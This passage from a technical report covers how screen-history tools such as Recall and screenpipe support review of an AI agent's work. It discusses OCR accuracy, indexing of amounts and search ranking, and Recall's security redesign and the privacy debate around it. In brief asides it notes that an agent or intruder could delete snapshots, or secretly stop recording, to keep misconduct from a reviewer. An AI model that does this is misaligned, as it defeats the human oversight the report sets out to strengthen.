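Trigrams don't solve the original problem, though. A search for 1250 requires both "125" and "250", and the comma on the screen breaks up the first. FTS5 also can't use this index to search for fewer than three characters. Trigrams are more useful against OCR errors in long strings. The supplier's address has 27 characters, so it has 25 trigrams, and one misread letter changes at most three of them. An ordinary search fails because it requires all 25, but a program that ranks frames by how many trigrams they share with the query would still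 put the frame with the misread address near the top.

#### A separate field for amounts

To find an amount however it is written, the program has to convert it to one standard form before storing it. It can look for patterns that resemble amounts, remove currency signs and thousands separators, and save the value as a whole number of cents. Here the result is 125000, which the program stores in its own column, alongside the frame number, currency and original text. The program converts queries in the same way, so searching for 1250, 1,250 or $1,250.00 finds the payment. A numeric column also lets the reviewer search for all amounts between 1,200 and 1,300, or above an approval limit.

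The table's entries for the default tokens apply to phrase queries, and those for the amount field apply only if the program has recognised each number's format correctly.

| On the screen | Search | Default tokens | Trigrams | Amount field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 | found | found | found |
| 1,250.00 | 1250 | missed | missed | found |
| 1,250.00 | 250.00 | false match | false match | no match |
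| 1,250,000 | 1,250 | false match | false match | no match |
| 1.250,00 | 1,250.00 | found | missed | found |

Recognising the format is the difficult part. "1.250" means one and a quarter in Britain and one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany, and a single screen can show both styles. When the rest of the page doesn't show which reading is right, the program can store both and accept an occasional false match. The patterns will also pick up some dates and version numbers, and they will miss amounts that the OCR has damaged, such as 1,25O.00 with a letter O. The amount field should therefore supplement the ordinary index.

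A similar column for e-mail addresses would store each address whole and in lower case, so that a reviewer could search for an exact match. Account numbers need their spaces removed, because banks often print them in groups of four. APSW supports this approach with a tokenizer that extracts strings matching a given pattern, then passes the remaining text to an ordinary tokenizer. According to the manual, several indexes can also share one copy of the text, so a program can use one for broad searches and another for exact ones.

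### Ranking and highlighting

A common word can match thousands of frames, so the program has to decide which to show first. FTS5's built-in method is BM25, which gives a frame more points for containing rare search terms, and for containing them often relative to its length. For each search term it computes

ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A))

and adds up the results. N is the number of frames and n the number that contain the term. The term occurs f times in this frame, which is L tokens long, and the average frame is A tokens long. FTS5 sets k to 1.2 and b to 0.75. In a history of 10,000 frames, a supplier's name that occurs in 20 of them has a rarity factor of 6.2, while "invoice", which occurs in 500, has one of 2.9.

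The adjustment for length suits articles better than screens. If a term occurs once, the second factor is about 1.26 in a frame half the average length and 0.71 in one twice the average. A small notification that mentions the supplier therefore ranks above a crowded frame with the invoice and the payment form side by side, even though a reviewer could use the crowded frame to compare them. Thirty near-copies of a form will also get almost the same score and can fill the first page of results. Grouping consecutive frames from the same window prevents this. For a review of an agent's work, it often makes sense to list the groups by time instead of relevance.

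To highlight a match, the program needs the word's position on the screen. The index stores only a token's place in the sequence, so the recorder must also save a box for each piece of text. screenpipe stores these boxes as fractions of the monitor's width and height. A word whose box begins 0.42 of the way across and 0.31 of the way down starts at about pixel 806, 335 on a 1920 × 1080 frame, and at 403, 167 on a copy half that size. With accessibility text, the box may surround a whole paragraph because some applications don't supply boxes for smaller pieces. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the image of the paragraph into words and matching them to the known text.

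### Searching by meaning

If the conference organiser had forgotten the words "seated capacity", she might have typed "how many people fit in the hall". A full-text search would probably miss the sentence she wanted. A semantic search could put the right frame near the top, because the query and the sentence should have fairly similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

The same method works on pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a user can find an image that contains no text by typing a description of it. Willison learned that the Recall preview ran both OCR and a model of this type on its screenshots, and gave "blue dress" as an example of a search the model would allow.

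Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a semantic index that converts images and text into embeddings, and a separate store for the snapshots with their times and window titles. Stanford and colleagues found two files for the semantic index in the preview, one for text and one for images. Both used DiskANN, a Microsoft method that links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search follows these links towards the closest match instead of comparing the query with every embedding. This is much faster but can miss a few good results.

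The investigators couldn't get semantic search to work. They looked at pictures of puppies and then searched for "dogs", but Recall didn't return the pictures. They thought the likely cause was the unofficial method they had used to run the preview on an unsupported machine, so the test is weak evidence of how Recall performs on a Copilot+ PC.

Recall groups its results into text matches and visual matches, according to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*. It also labels some results as close or related. A search for "thin crust pizza" may bring up a four-cheese pizza or a vegetable flatbread as a related match, which is useful to someone who half remembers a recipe. But a close match typically contains "at least one of the search terms", so a reviewer who searches for "Mill Parts 1,250.00" could get a frame with the right supplier and a different amount.

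### Why embeddings are weak on exact numbers

Two payment confirmations that differ in one number have nearly the same general meaning, so their embeddings may differ very little. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings capture such differences. They wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model got a question right if its embedding of the question was closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one.

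The 13 models averaged 54%, while guessing would give 50%. They averaged 62% on decimals such as 0.8, their best result, and exactly 50% on four-digit whole numbers. Writing those whole numbers with a comma, as payment forms usually do, helped little. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models, reached 53.3%.

These questions asked whether a number was above or below a limit, which is harder than finding the same number again. A search for 2,380 has the same digits as the text in the right frame, and some models may match them. The results are only indirect evidence about exact searches, but they show that the models often fail to retain a number's value.

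Representing the size of numbers more accurately wouldn't necessarily help. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, found that some older embeddings of single words accurately represented the size of numbers up to 1,000. But a model that represents size well may place 2,380 very close to 2,381 because the amounts are almost equal, even though someone checking a payment of 2,380 needs the exact amount.

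Longer text makes this problem worse. If the program computes one embedding for a screen of 300 words, the amount is a tiny part of what the embedding represents. Splitting the screen into short passages gives each number more weight but requires storing many more embeddings, and two versions of the same sentence with different amounts will still be hard to tell apart.

A search tool can avoid the problem by using each method for the part of the query it suits. For "the payment of 1,250 to the parts company", it can keep only the frames with 1,250 in the amount field, then rank them by how well they match the rest of the description. If no frame contains the amount, the tool should report that before offering similar results.

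## Measuring how often search finds what was on screen

When a search for 1,250 finds nothing, the reviewer needs to know how often the tool misses amounts that really were on screen. An OCR engine's accuracy figure doesn't answer that, because it describes an earlier step. There are four things to measure:

- Character accuracy is the share of characters the engine gets right. Testers count the characters they would have to insert (i), substitute (s) or delete (d) to turn the engine's output into the true text. For a true text of n characters, the accuracy is 1 − (i + s + d)/n.
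- Exact accuracy is the share of whole strings, such as amounts or addresses, that the engine reads without a single error.
- Hit rate and precision describe the search results, as defined earlier.
- User success is the share of questions that a person answers correctly with the tool.

A good score on one of these measures does little to predict the score on the next. An engine that reads 1,250.00 as 1,260.00 gets seven of the eight characters right, but a search for the true amount misses the frame. Another engine may garble half a page, but the search will still work if the reviewer's word is in the other half. A search can also find the right frame but rank it fortieth, where a reviewer is unlikely to look.

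Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, found a gap between character accuracy and hit rate when they extracted chat messages from screen recordings of online games. They transcribed two hours of video by hand, 10,731 messages in all, and compared the transcript with Tesseract's output. Using simple variations of the original frames, Tesseract recovered only 71% of the messages because the moving scenery behind the chat window made it miss the rest. The messages it did recover were on average 96% similar to the true text, so scoring only those would have made Tesseract look nearly perfect.

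Some accuracy measures leave out the errors that matter most to a reviewer. *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014) describes one, meant for text search, that excludes misread numbers because they supposedly don't affect retrieval. That may be reasonable for finding articles on a subject, but a reviewer checking a payment needs the numbers to be right.

### From characters to whole strings

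If an engine reads each character correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads a string of n characters correctly with probability p^n. That probability is p^8 for the amount 1,250.00, which has eight characters, and p^24 for a Spanish international bank account number, which has 24.

| Character accuracy | 4 characters | 8 characters | 24 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |
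| 99% | 96% | 92% | 79% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 62% |
| 97% | 89% | 78% | 48% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 8% |

*Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) gives Tesseract 4.0's character accuracy on clean documents as 97–98%. By the formula, an engine with that accuracy would misread 38–52% of the account numbers.

Real errors tend to come in clusters, though. Data from an early screen-history project show how much this matters. In *Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots*, Chiatti, Cho and colleagues (2018) worked with more than a million screenshots, taken every five seconds on the phones and laptops of 54 people. They selected 13,172 phone screenshots, and three annotators transcribed 1,360 of them. Their program converted each image to black and white, cut it into blocks of text and passed the blocks to Tesseract.

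The best version reached a character accuracy of 74.84% and a word accuracy of 66.15%. If the errors had been independent, the engine would have read only 23% (0.7484^5) of five-letter words correctly. It did almost three times as well because the errors clustered around icons, unusual fonts, faint text and overlapping blocks, leaving many other words error-free. The researchers also built a search engine for the screenshots, but they measured only the quality of the text, not the hit rate of searches.

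When errors cluster, the formula underestimates the share of strings read correctly on average, but overestimates it where the errors are concentrated. Suppose an engine reads nine-tenths of a screen perfectly and the rest, a payments table in small grey type, with 90% character accuracy. Its overall character accuracy is 99%. If 24-character strings are spread evenly over the screen, it reads 91% of them correctly, compared with the 79% the formula gives in the table above. But if all the payment amounts are in the grey type, it reads only 43% of the eight-character amounts correctly. A team that cares about amounts therefore has to measure accuracy on amounts, in the applications where they appear.

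### Why repeated frames help less than expected

A payment form may stay open for a minute and appear in many frames, and the search needs only one correct reading. Extra frames may add little, though, because most OCR engines give the same output for identical pixels, and many recorders discard identical frames anyway. If an engine had an independent 80% chance of reading the amount in each frame, three frames would give a 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, chance of at least one correct reading. If the engine still reads 80% of amounts correctly in any one frame, but three-quarters of its failures recur in every frame, the hit rate can't rise above 85%, however long the form stays open.

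Even separate attempts by different AI systems can produce the same error. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), ten agents looked up figures in 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts, with three attempts at each of 70 questions. The most common cause of failure was a misread digit. One correct answer was 6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 was faint and looked like a 6. Of the 30 attempts at that question, 11 were right and 16 gave the same wrong number, with a 6 in place of the 8. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. The agents shared an OCR service, which probably explains some of the agreement, but all the frames in a screen history usually go through one OCR engine too. These were old scans, so the failure rates don't carry over to computer screens.

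Repeated frames are more useful when the picture changes slightly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv6*, tested whether Baidu's OCR engine gave the same reading when they cropped text with wider or narrower margins. The largest version gave the same reading for 75% of the samples, and its predecessor for 55%. Scrolling or resizing a window might therefore lead the engine to correctly read an amount it had misread. It might also cause a new misreading, but the index keeps both readings, so the search can still find the frame.

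A recorder can create such variation itself. Kaushik and Hasan made six versions of each frame with blurring, inverted colours and similar changes. If the OCR engine's confidence was low, they suppressed the background and tried six more. If that failed, they ran OCR on each line separately. The full procedure recovered 92% of the messages, up from 71%, with an average similarity of 97%. However, one frame may need a dozen or more OCR passes.

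### How current engines read screens

*MobileDreamer* (2026), which describes a system that predicts what a phone app will show after an action, reports the most direct recent measurement on interface screenshots. Three people checked the output of PaddleOCR-VL, a small vision-language model (one that takes in images and produces text), on 300 screenshots. Of the elements the model extracted, 96.8% were correct, but it found only 88.7% of those it should have. On 12.5% of the screenshots it misread something, on 5.2% it reported something that wasn't there, and on 23.4% it missed something.

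Those figures also suggest that the missed elements were concentrated on some screens. If all the screens had about the same number of elements, the model must have missed between a third and a half of the elements on each affected screen, on average. Missing text is worse for search than misread text, because no change to the query can match words that aren't in the index.

Zhang and colleagues report that the new engine reached 82.5% recognition accuracy on the "screen displays" category of Baidu's own benchmark, up from 68.1% for the previous server version. Qwen3-VL-235B, the best general-purpose model they tested, scored 73.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.7%. All of them did worse on characters that look alike, where the new engine scored 64.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 49.1%. The researchers don't define "screen displays", and the category may include photographs of electronic displays, which are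 harder to read than screenshots.

Transcription accuracy depends heavily on text size. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) generated 50 eye-test charts and had vision-language models transcribe them. Most models kept a character accuracy of at least 90% until the letters were about five pixels high. At four pixels, GPT-6 Astra fell to 27% and GPT-5 to 11%. A digit ten pixels high in the original frame is five pixels high in a half-size copy, right at that limit. At 90% accuracy per character, a model would read 1,250.00 correctly only 43% of the time.

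In these tests, each model looked at each image once. Tang and Shin note that models read degraded text much better when they can reason about the image step by step, but this takes one to seven minutes per image. Even at one minute each, a day's 3,840 frames would take 64 hours. A reviewer could still use this method to check a doubtful digit in a single frame.

Vision-language models can also replace odd text with something more plausible, an error that is hard to notice. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. On unaltered English pages, Tesseract misread 0.40% of the words and Gemini-3-Flash 0.35%. When the researchers scrambled the letters inside words, some models restored the original spelling. These corrections made up 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's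 errors on the scrambled words and 59% of the errors by olmOCR-2, a model built for OCR. Tesseract and Gemini-3-Flash made no such corrections.

In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word at a time. It corrected between 8% and 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more, and it never turned a string of random letters back into the original word. The study altered letters, not amounts, so it mainly shows a risk of misreading names. If a fraudulent invoice came from "Mlil Parts", a model might index it as "Mill Parts". A search for the real supplier would then return the fake invoice, and the indexed text would not show the misspelling.

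An accuracy figure from one kind of image may not hold for another. Tesseract's error rate was 0.40% on clean pages, while in the 2018 project an early release of Tesseract 4 had a word error rate of 34% on phone screenshots. The two studies used different versions and counted errors slightly differently, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap.

### From text to search results

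*How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016), a study of old Finnish newspapers, cites an experiment by Savoy and Naji on how OCR errors affect search. They scored each search by the position of the first correct result: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. An error rate of 5% reduced the average score by about 17%, and a rate of 20% reduced it by about 46%.

A newspaper article often repeats its important words, which gives a search several chances to match, but an amount may appear only once on a payment form. The same error rate could therefore cause more missed results in screen histories than in newspapers, at least when the reviewer searches for a number.

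The success rates of the steps between the screen and the reviewer's answer multiply. If the recorder captures 90% of the relevant moments, the engine reads 90% of those correctly, the search returns 90% of what the engine read, and the reviewer recognises 90% of what the search returned, the reviewer finds 0.9^4, or 66%, of the relevant moments. The 90% for the last step may be too high, since participants in the Magentic-UI study overlooked errors even with the right screenshot available.

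### What fuzzy matching gains and loses

Fuzzy matching accepts text that differs slightly from the query. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, substitutions and deletions that turn one string into the other. If the search accepts one substituted character, and errors are independent substitutions, the chance of a hit rises from p^n to

p^n + n(1 − p)p^(n−1).

Allowing one wrong character raises the expected hit rate at 99% character accuracy from 92% to 99.7% for eight-character strings, and from 79% to 98% for 24-character strings. At 97% accuracy, the rate for 24-character strings rises from 48% to 84%. These gains are smaller when errors cluster, because a badly damaged string often has several wrong characters. The Finnish study cites one suggestion that fuzzy search can cope once word accuracy exceeds 80%. It also cites an experiment on newspapers with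 poor text recognition, in which even fuzzy matching too heavy for practical use gave only limited help.

Fuzzy matching works well on names, because few other names are likely to differ by only one letter. *Problem Solved?* (2025), which compares ways of extracting information from business documents, reports a check of 91 values that failed an exact match but passed a fuzzy one. Nearly all the fuzzy matches were correct, including "Jim Slatters" for "Jim Slattery".

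Amounts have far more neighbours. Replacing one digit of 1,250.00 produces 53 other six-digit amounts, any of which could be a real payment. The table shows which other amounts a search for 1,250.00 would return under three rules, assuming the program compares amounts as whole numbers of cents.

| On the screen | One digit replaced | One digit replaced, added or dropped | One look-alike swap (3/8, 5/6, 6/8, 1/7) |
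|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260.00 | match | match | match |
| 1,950.00 | match | match | no match |
| 12,500.00 | no match | match | no match |
| 125.00 | no match | match | no match |
| 1,520.00 | no match | no match | no match |

The middle rule is the most dangerous for a reviewer because, if an agent paid ten times too much, it would list the payment as a match for the correct amount.

The number of false matches depends on the amounts in the history. Suppose a search for 1,250.00 accepts one replaced digit, and the history contains 500 other payments between 1,000.00 and 1,999.99. If those payments are spread evenly over every cent in that range, the search will return a false match about once in every four or five searches. If they are all multiples of ten, which is closer to how people set prices, it will return about 90 payments that differ by one digit, along with about five other payments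 of exactly 1,250.00.

Accepting only look-alike swaps removes most of these. The search would still find the Treasury figure with the faint 8, but it would also return genuine payments of 1,260.00. The tool should list exact matches first and put possible misreadings in a separate group, with a crop of the original image beside each one. A tolerance based on the size of the number doesn't help, because, as Tambi and colleagues point out, a 1% margin would have accepted every wrong number the agents gave for the Treasury figure.

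A more precise method is to store every reading the engine considers for each character, along with its probability. Many engines discard all but the most likely. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) describes a database that keeps the alternatives. Simple queries found as little as 30% of the matches when only the most likely reading was stored, but nearly 100%, with a precision of up to 90%, when all the alternatives were. If the engine considered both 5 and 6 likely for a digit, a search for either finds the frame, but neither search finds a frame where that digit was clearly a 9.

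The disadvantage of storing alternative readings is the amount of data. Ten uncertain characters with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. The researchers tried keeping only the most likely readings of each line, but even hundreds of them hardly improved the hit rate. Storing alternatives only for amounts and account numbers would keep the total manageable.

### A test with planted strings

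A team can measure its own hit rate by putting known text on the screen and searching for it later. A small program displays each string and saves its exact spelling and when it appeared and disappeared. The program should vary conditions likely to affect the result. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand text in images, found that font size and style changed the scores, and that large, standard fonts nearly closed the gap between text in images and plain text. A test that used only such fonts would therefore overstate the hit rate.

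| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of the digits | 6, 9 and 14 pixels |
| Font | proportional, fixed-width |
| Theme | black on white, white on black, grey on grey |
| Time on screen | 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 seconds |
| Where it appears | web page, desktop application, picture of an invoice, remote desktop |

These values give 288 combinations, so two strings for each make 576. If the tool finds 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for the whole test and 4 points for a single theme. These margins are less reliable if failures cluster in a few conditions. Even if the tool finds all of 300 strings, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

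The strings should resemble what a reviewer will search for, such as amounts, account numbers, e-mail addresses and company names. Some of the names should be misspellings of ordinary words, because random letters alone would not reveal the rewriting that Lee and colleagues found. To measure precision, the team should also plant similar values, such as 1,250.00 and 1,260.00, at different times and count how often a search for one returns the other.

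Another program then searches for each string and counts a hit if a returned frame falls within the time the string was on screen. This program should compare the text character by character. When Tambi and colleagues had a language model grade their agents' answers against the correct ones, it marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off.

The team should record whether each missed string was lost in capture, OCR or search. Suppose 500 of the 576 strings appear in a saved frame, the OCR engine reads 430 of those exactly, and an exact search returns 425. The hit rate is 74%. Better capture could recover up to 76 more strings, better OCR up to 70, and better exact search only five.

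Planting strings also avoids errors in the reference text. Chiatti and colleagues gained about six percentage points of character accuracy just by correcting their annotators' transcriptions, compared with two from a newer version of Tesseract. Accessibility text is also an easy reference to collect, but it can be badly incomplete. *Coati* (2026), an agent that operates Android phones, had an overlay that hid the app underneath from the accessibility system, which returned only 2 of 63 elements.

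A program can't measure user success, so the last part of the test needs people who didn't plant the strings. They should get questions a reviewer might have, such as "How much did the agent pay Mill Parts on Tuesday?", but not the exact string to search for. Some questions should be about payments that never happened. The team should count wrong answers separately from "I couldn't find it", because someone who confidently reports the wrong amount is less likely to look again.

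The results apply only to the version and settings the team tested. Baidu's engine gained 14 points on "screen displays" from one generation to the next, and screenpipe uses a different engine on each operating system. The team therefore needs to repeat the test after every update and on every system its agents use.

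## Securing the history: what went wrong with Recall and what Microsoft changed

A screen history with a high hit rate is as useful to an intruder as to its owner. Anyone who breaks into a computer can already copy its files, but a screen history also exposes things the owner never saved as files, such as chat messages, bank balances and pages from a clinic's website. Its text index lets the intruder search all of them at once.

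Suppose someone steals 60 working days of frames. At the 3,840 frames a day that screenpipe's documentation estimates, that is 230,400 frames, and looking at each for two seconds would take 128 hours. With the index, the thief can type "account number" or a person's name and get the matching frames in under a second.

The text is also quicker to steal than the pictures. A screen of 300 words holds about 2,000 characters, so the text of all those frames would be about 460 MB, even if the recorder kept every duplicate. A connection that uploads 10 megabits a second could send it in about six minutes. Sending 25 GB of snapshots, roughly three months' worth in Recall, would take more than five and a half hours over the same connection.

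Malware can take screenshots without a screen history, and Microsoft points out that Recall uses the same general Windows screenshot functions as many other programs. But without a history, malware can only record what appears after it arrives. If a history already covers T days when the malware arrives, and the owner discovers it m days later, the history raises the number of days exposed from m to T + m, a factor of 1 + T/m. This factor is largest for owners who catch the intruder early. With a 90-day history, the intruder sees 31 times as many days if the malware is found after three days, but only twice as many if it is found after 90.

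### From announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* compared using it to "having photographic memory" and promised that snapshots would stay on the PC, and that users could delete them, pause recording or exclude particular apps and websites. The preview was due on 18 June, the day the first of these PCs went on sale.

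Outsiders examined the preview before then and found that it kept its data unencrypted. In early June, a simple program named Total Recall copied everything Recall had stored. *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, a later post by Sahib for the browser maker Brave, describes the original store as a "local plaintext database" open to malware and to anyone with access to the machine. The terminal commands that Stanford and colleagues found in the store are a particular risk, because people sometimes type passwords into commands.

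Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, but it was most likely referring to disk encryption, which scrambles the whole drive. This protects the data if a thief steals the laptop while it is switched off. Once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, and malware running under the owner's account usually has that permission.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, called Recall "a dangerous honeypot for hackers" in an interview published by Axios on 5 June (*Signal's Meredith Whittaker*, 2024). Microsoft replied that users could delete snapshots and choose what to exclude. Neither control would have stopped a program from copying the remaining snapshots.

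Two days later, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before they could search. Microsoft also encrypted the search index and promised to decrypt snapshots only after the user passed that check.

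On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch and said it would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. The test was to start within weeks, but in an update of 21 August Microsoft (2024) moved it to October. In early September, users noticed Recall in the list of Windows features they could remove. Microsoft called that a bug, but on 27 September, when it published Recall's redesigned security architecture, it announced that users would be able to remove Recall.

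Microsoft still planned on 1 October 2024 to give Recall to the first Windows Insiders that month, according to *New experiences coming to Copilot+ PCs and Windows 11* (2024). They got it on 22 November, according to *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). It ran only on PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips until 6 December, when Microsoft added PCs with AMD and Intel chips. The company invited security researchers to examine the new design and report weaknesses through its bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports.

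Recall's general release began on 25 April 2025, just over ten months after the original date. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced a gradual rollout over the following month, with release in the European Economic Area later in the year. Microsoft kept "preview" in the product's name.

### What the redesign protects

When a user opens the redesigned Recall to search, Windows Hello checks their identity. If the check succeeds, the PC's security chip lets Recall use the user's encryption key. Software in a protected area of memory decrypts the data with that key, and Recall shows the results in an ordinary window.

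#### Encryption

Microsoft now encrypts the snapshots and the database of embeddings at all times, in addition to requiring disk encryption. A program that copied the files as Total Recall did would get unreadable data, and so would someone who signs in to another account on the PC.

Encryption keeps the snapshots secret, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from deleting them, because a program can erase or damage an encrypted file without the key. If an agent or an intruder with sufficient permissions removes a day of snapshots, the reviewer loses that evidence.

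#### Keys in the security chip

Recall's database is encrypted, and Windows protects the keys with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can use a key without exposing it to ordinary software. Windows also ties each key to one user's Windows Hello identity. An intruder who copies the database to another computer therefore can't open it there. Copilot+ PCs also contain Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed to make keys much harder to extract, even if an attacker has the PC or has tricked its owner into installing malware.

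The disadvantage is that users can lose their history if their PC is damaged or replaced. When the Insider preview began, Microsoft warned that it couldn't restore snapshots for someone who removed Windows Hello, reset the PC or moved to a new one, because it had no access to the keys. It planned to let users back up their keys in a later update. Without a key backup, a company that copied an agent's snapshots to a spare drive each night couldn't read them if the agent's PC failed.

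The chip also doesn't protect against misuse on the original PC. After a successful sign-in, it has to let Recall use the key, and it can't check whether the owner wanted the search that follows.

#### The enclave

To search encrypted data, a program has to decrypt it in memory, where other software might read it. Recall decrypts its data inside a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave, which Microsoft's *VBS Enclaves* defines as a protected area inside a program's memory, isolated from the program itself and the rest of the system.

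The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates the enclave by controlling which parts of memory each component can read. It gives the enclave a higher level of trust than ordinary Windows programs. An administrator can normally read almost anything on a PC, but Microsoft says an enclave can protect encryption keys even from a malicious administrator. This makes it a defence against malware with an administrator's powers, which file permissions alone wouldn't stop.

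The enclave still has to exchange data with the program around it. Microsoft calls the point of exchange a new trust boundary, meaning that the enclave's developers must treat everything that crosses it as possibly hostile. The data may include a snapshot of a web page or e-mail that an attacker wrote, and a mistake in the code that handles it could weaken the enclave's isolation.

Results also have to leave the enclave before a person can read them. Once the owner opens a snapshot, malware can capture it from the screen like any other window. Malware that can also control the search box or intercept results on their way to the window may get far more than the owner meant to open. How much it gets depends on how tightly the enclave limits each request and how soon it locks again. For example, decrypting only the few frames on display exposes less than unlocking the whole history for an hour.

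#### Windows Hello

The sign-in check protects the history when the owner leaves the PC unlocked. A colleague who sits down at it can read any open e-mail but must pass the check to open Recall or change its settings.

Recall requires a version of Windows Hello called Enhanced Sign-in Security, which is meant to stop malware from faking a successful check or stealing biometric data. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, the camera sends an image of the user's face to protected memory, where isolated software compares it with a stored template. A compatible fingerprint reader does the comparison on its own chip, and Windows verifies the reader using a certificate installed at the factory. After a match, the isolated software authorizes the TPM over a secure channel to use the user's keys.

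Copilot+ PCs have this protection on by default, but users can turn it off, for instance to sign in with an external camera. The setting applies to the whole PC, and Microsoft warns that when several people share a machine, the lowest level of Windows Hello security applies. A company that relies on this protection should therefore check the setting on every PC.

#### Opting in and removing the feature

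Each user of a PC has to opt in to Recall separately, so someone who never turns it on has no Recall history to steal. An icon in the system tray shows when Recall is saving snapshots. Users can also remove the feature from Windows. In the November 2024 preview, removing it left its program files on the disk. With the general release, Microsoft warned only that Windows might temporarily keep some non-executable files.

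On PCs that an organisation manages, Recall is absent by default. Administrators can make it available, but only the employee can turn on snapshot saving.

Removing Recall protects the owner only from Recall. Another recorder may still be running, and the owner's messages may still appear in the screen histories of people who received them.

### When the intruder can sign in

Recall's key protection works only if whoever passes the Windows Hello check is entitled to see the history, which is often not the case at home. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) explains that people who live together can watch each other type passwords and pick up each other's devices, and that physical closeness can defeat even biometric sign-in. A partner could, for example, hold a sleeping person's finger to the sensor.

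*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), which is about smartphones, assumes that such a partner has little technical skill but already has authenticated access, either by knowing the password or by having registered a fingerprint or face on the device. A partner who can open Recall only has to type a name to search it, whereas a thief might need special software to extract the database. Sahib cites intimate partner violence as one situation in which a lasting record of someone's browsing is especially open to abuse.

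Recall requires users to set up face or fingerprint recognition, but Microsoft said in the Insider announcement that a PIN would also release the keys. Where that option remains, anyone who knows the PIN can see the whole history. This may include a partner who was given the PIN for convenience, before either person had a reason to distrust the other.

A partner with the PIN might also turn Recall on without asking. The tray icon would reveal this to someone who knew what it meant, but a person who had never heard of Recall might think the icon was a normal part of Windows.

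Changing the PIN and deleting the snapshots can be dangerous for a victim of abuse. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* notes that advocates sometimes advise victims to leave an abuser's digital access in place, because cutting it off can lead to other forms of abuse. An empty timeline could have the same effect by alerting the abuser. A way to secretly stop recording would help the victim, but it would also help an employee or an agent's operator hide misconduct from a reviewer.

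Coercion at work can be less obvious. Microsoft prevents administrators from viewing an employee's snapshots, but no technical control stops a manager from asking the employee to open Recall and scroll back to a particular day. The fingerprint sensor can confirm the employee's identity, but it can't detect whether they felt free to refuse.

### Microsoft's case and its critics'

Microsoft defends Recall by pointing to local processing and user control. Recall needs no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, the company can't view the snapshots and doesn't share them with third parties, and any future option to share data will require "fully informed explicit action by the user".

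Recall stores screen history on the user's PC, so an attacker has to break into each PC separately. If a company kept everyone's history on its servers, a single break-in could expose millions of people. Local storage also prevents Microsoft's employees from accessing the data.

Whittaker made the opposite case again in December 2025, with Udbhav Tiwari, also of Signal. Their *AI Agent, AI Spy* called Recall a "centralized, high-value target". They meant centralisation within each PC, so this doesn't contradict the point about separate PCs. Recall gathers text from every application on a machine, including applications whose developers took care to keep it apart. An attacker who would once have had to break into a person's messages, bank account and medical records separately could find traces of all three in one place.

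They argue that this defeats end-to-end encryption, which protects a message between the sender's device and the recipient's. The recipient's device has to decrypt the message to display it, and Recall can then save a picture of it. Signal doesn't control that copy, however well Microsoft protects it.

When Recall captures a message, the sender may not know that the copy exists, and deleting the message doesn't remove it. Microsoft's controls give the PC's user a choice but give no say to the other people who appear on the screen. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) makes this objection to the redesigned version, and Signal and Brave responded by blocking Recall from their applications. Better encryption can't resolve the objection, because it is to the snapshots' existence.

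The critics also doubt that local processing guarantees privacy in the long run. jlund points out that an AI model running on someone's own computer could still read their documents to build a profile for advertising. Microsoft says it doesn't do this, but users have to trust that future updates won't change that. A chip that protects a key from thieves can't stop an update from changing how software with permission to use the key behaves.

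Recall occasionally downloads icons and other details from websites that appear in snapshots, and in the European Economic Area users can also export their snapshots to other apps and websites. They can export the last 7 days, the last 30 days or everything, or start a continuous export, which Windows reminds them about every 30 days. Microsoft encrypts the exported data and gives the user a code that lets a chosen recipient read it. After that, the data's safety depends on how well the recipient protects it. On PCs that an organisation manages, export is off unless an administrator allows it.

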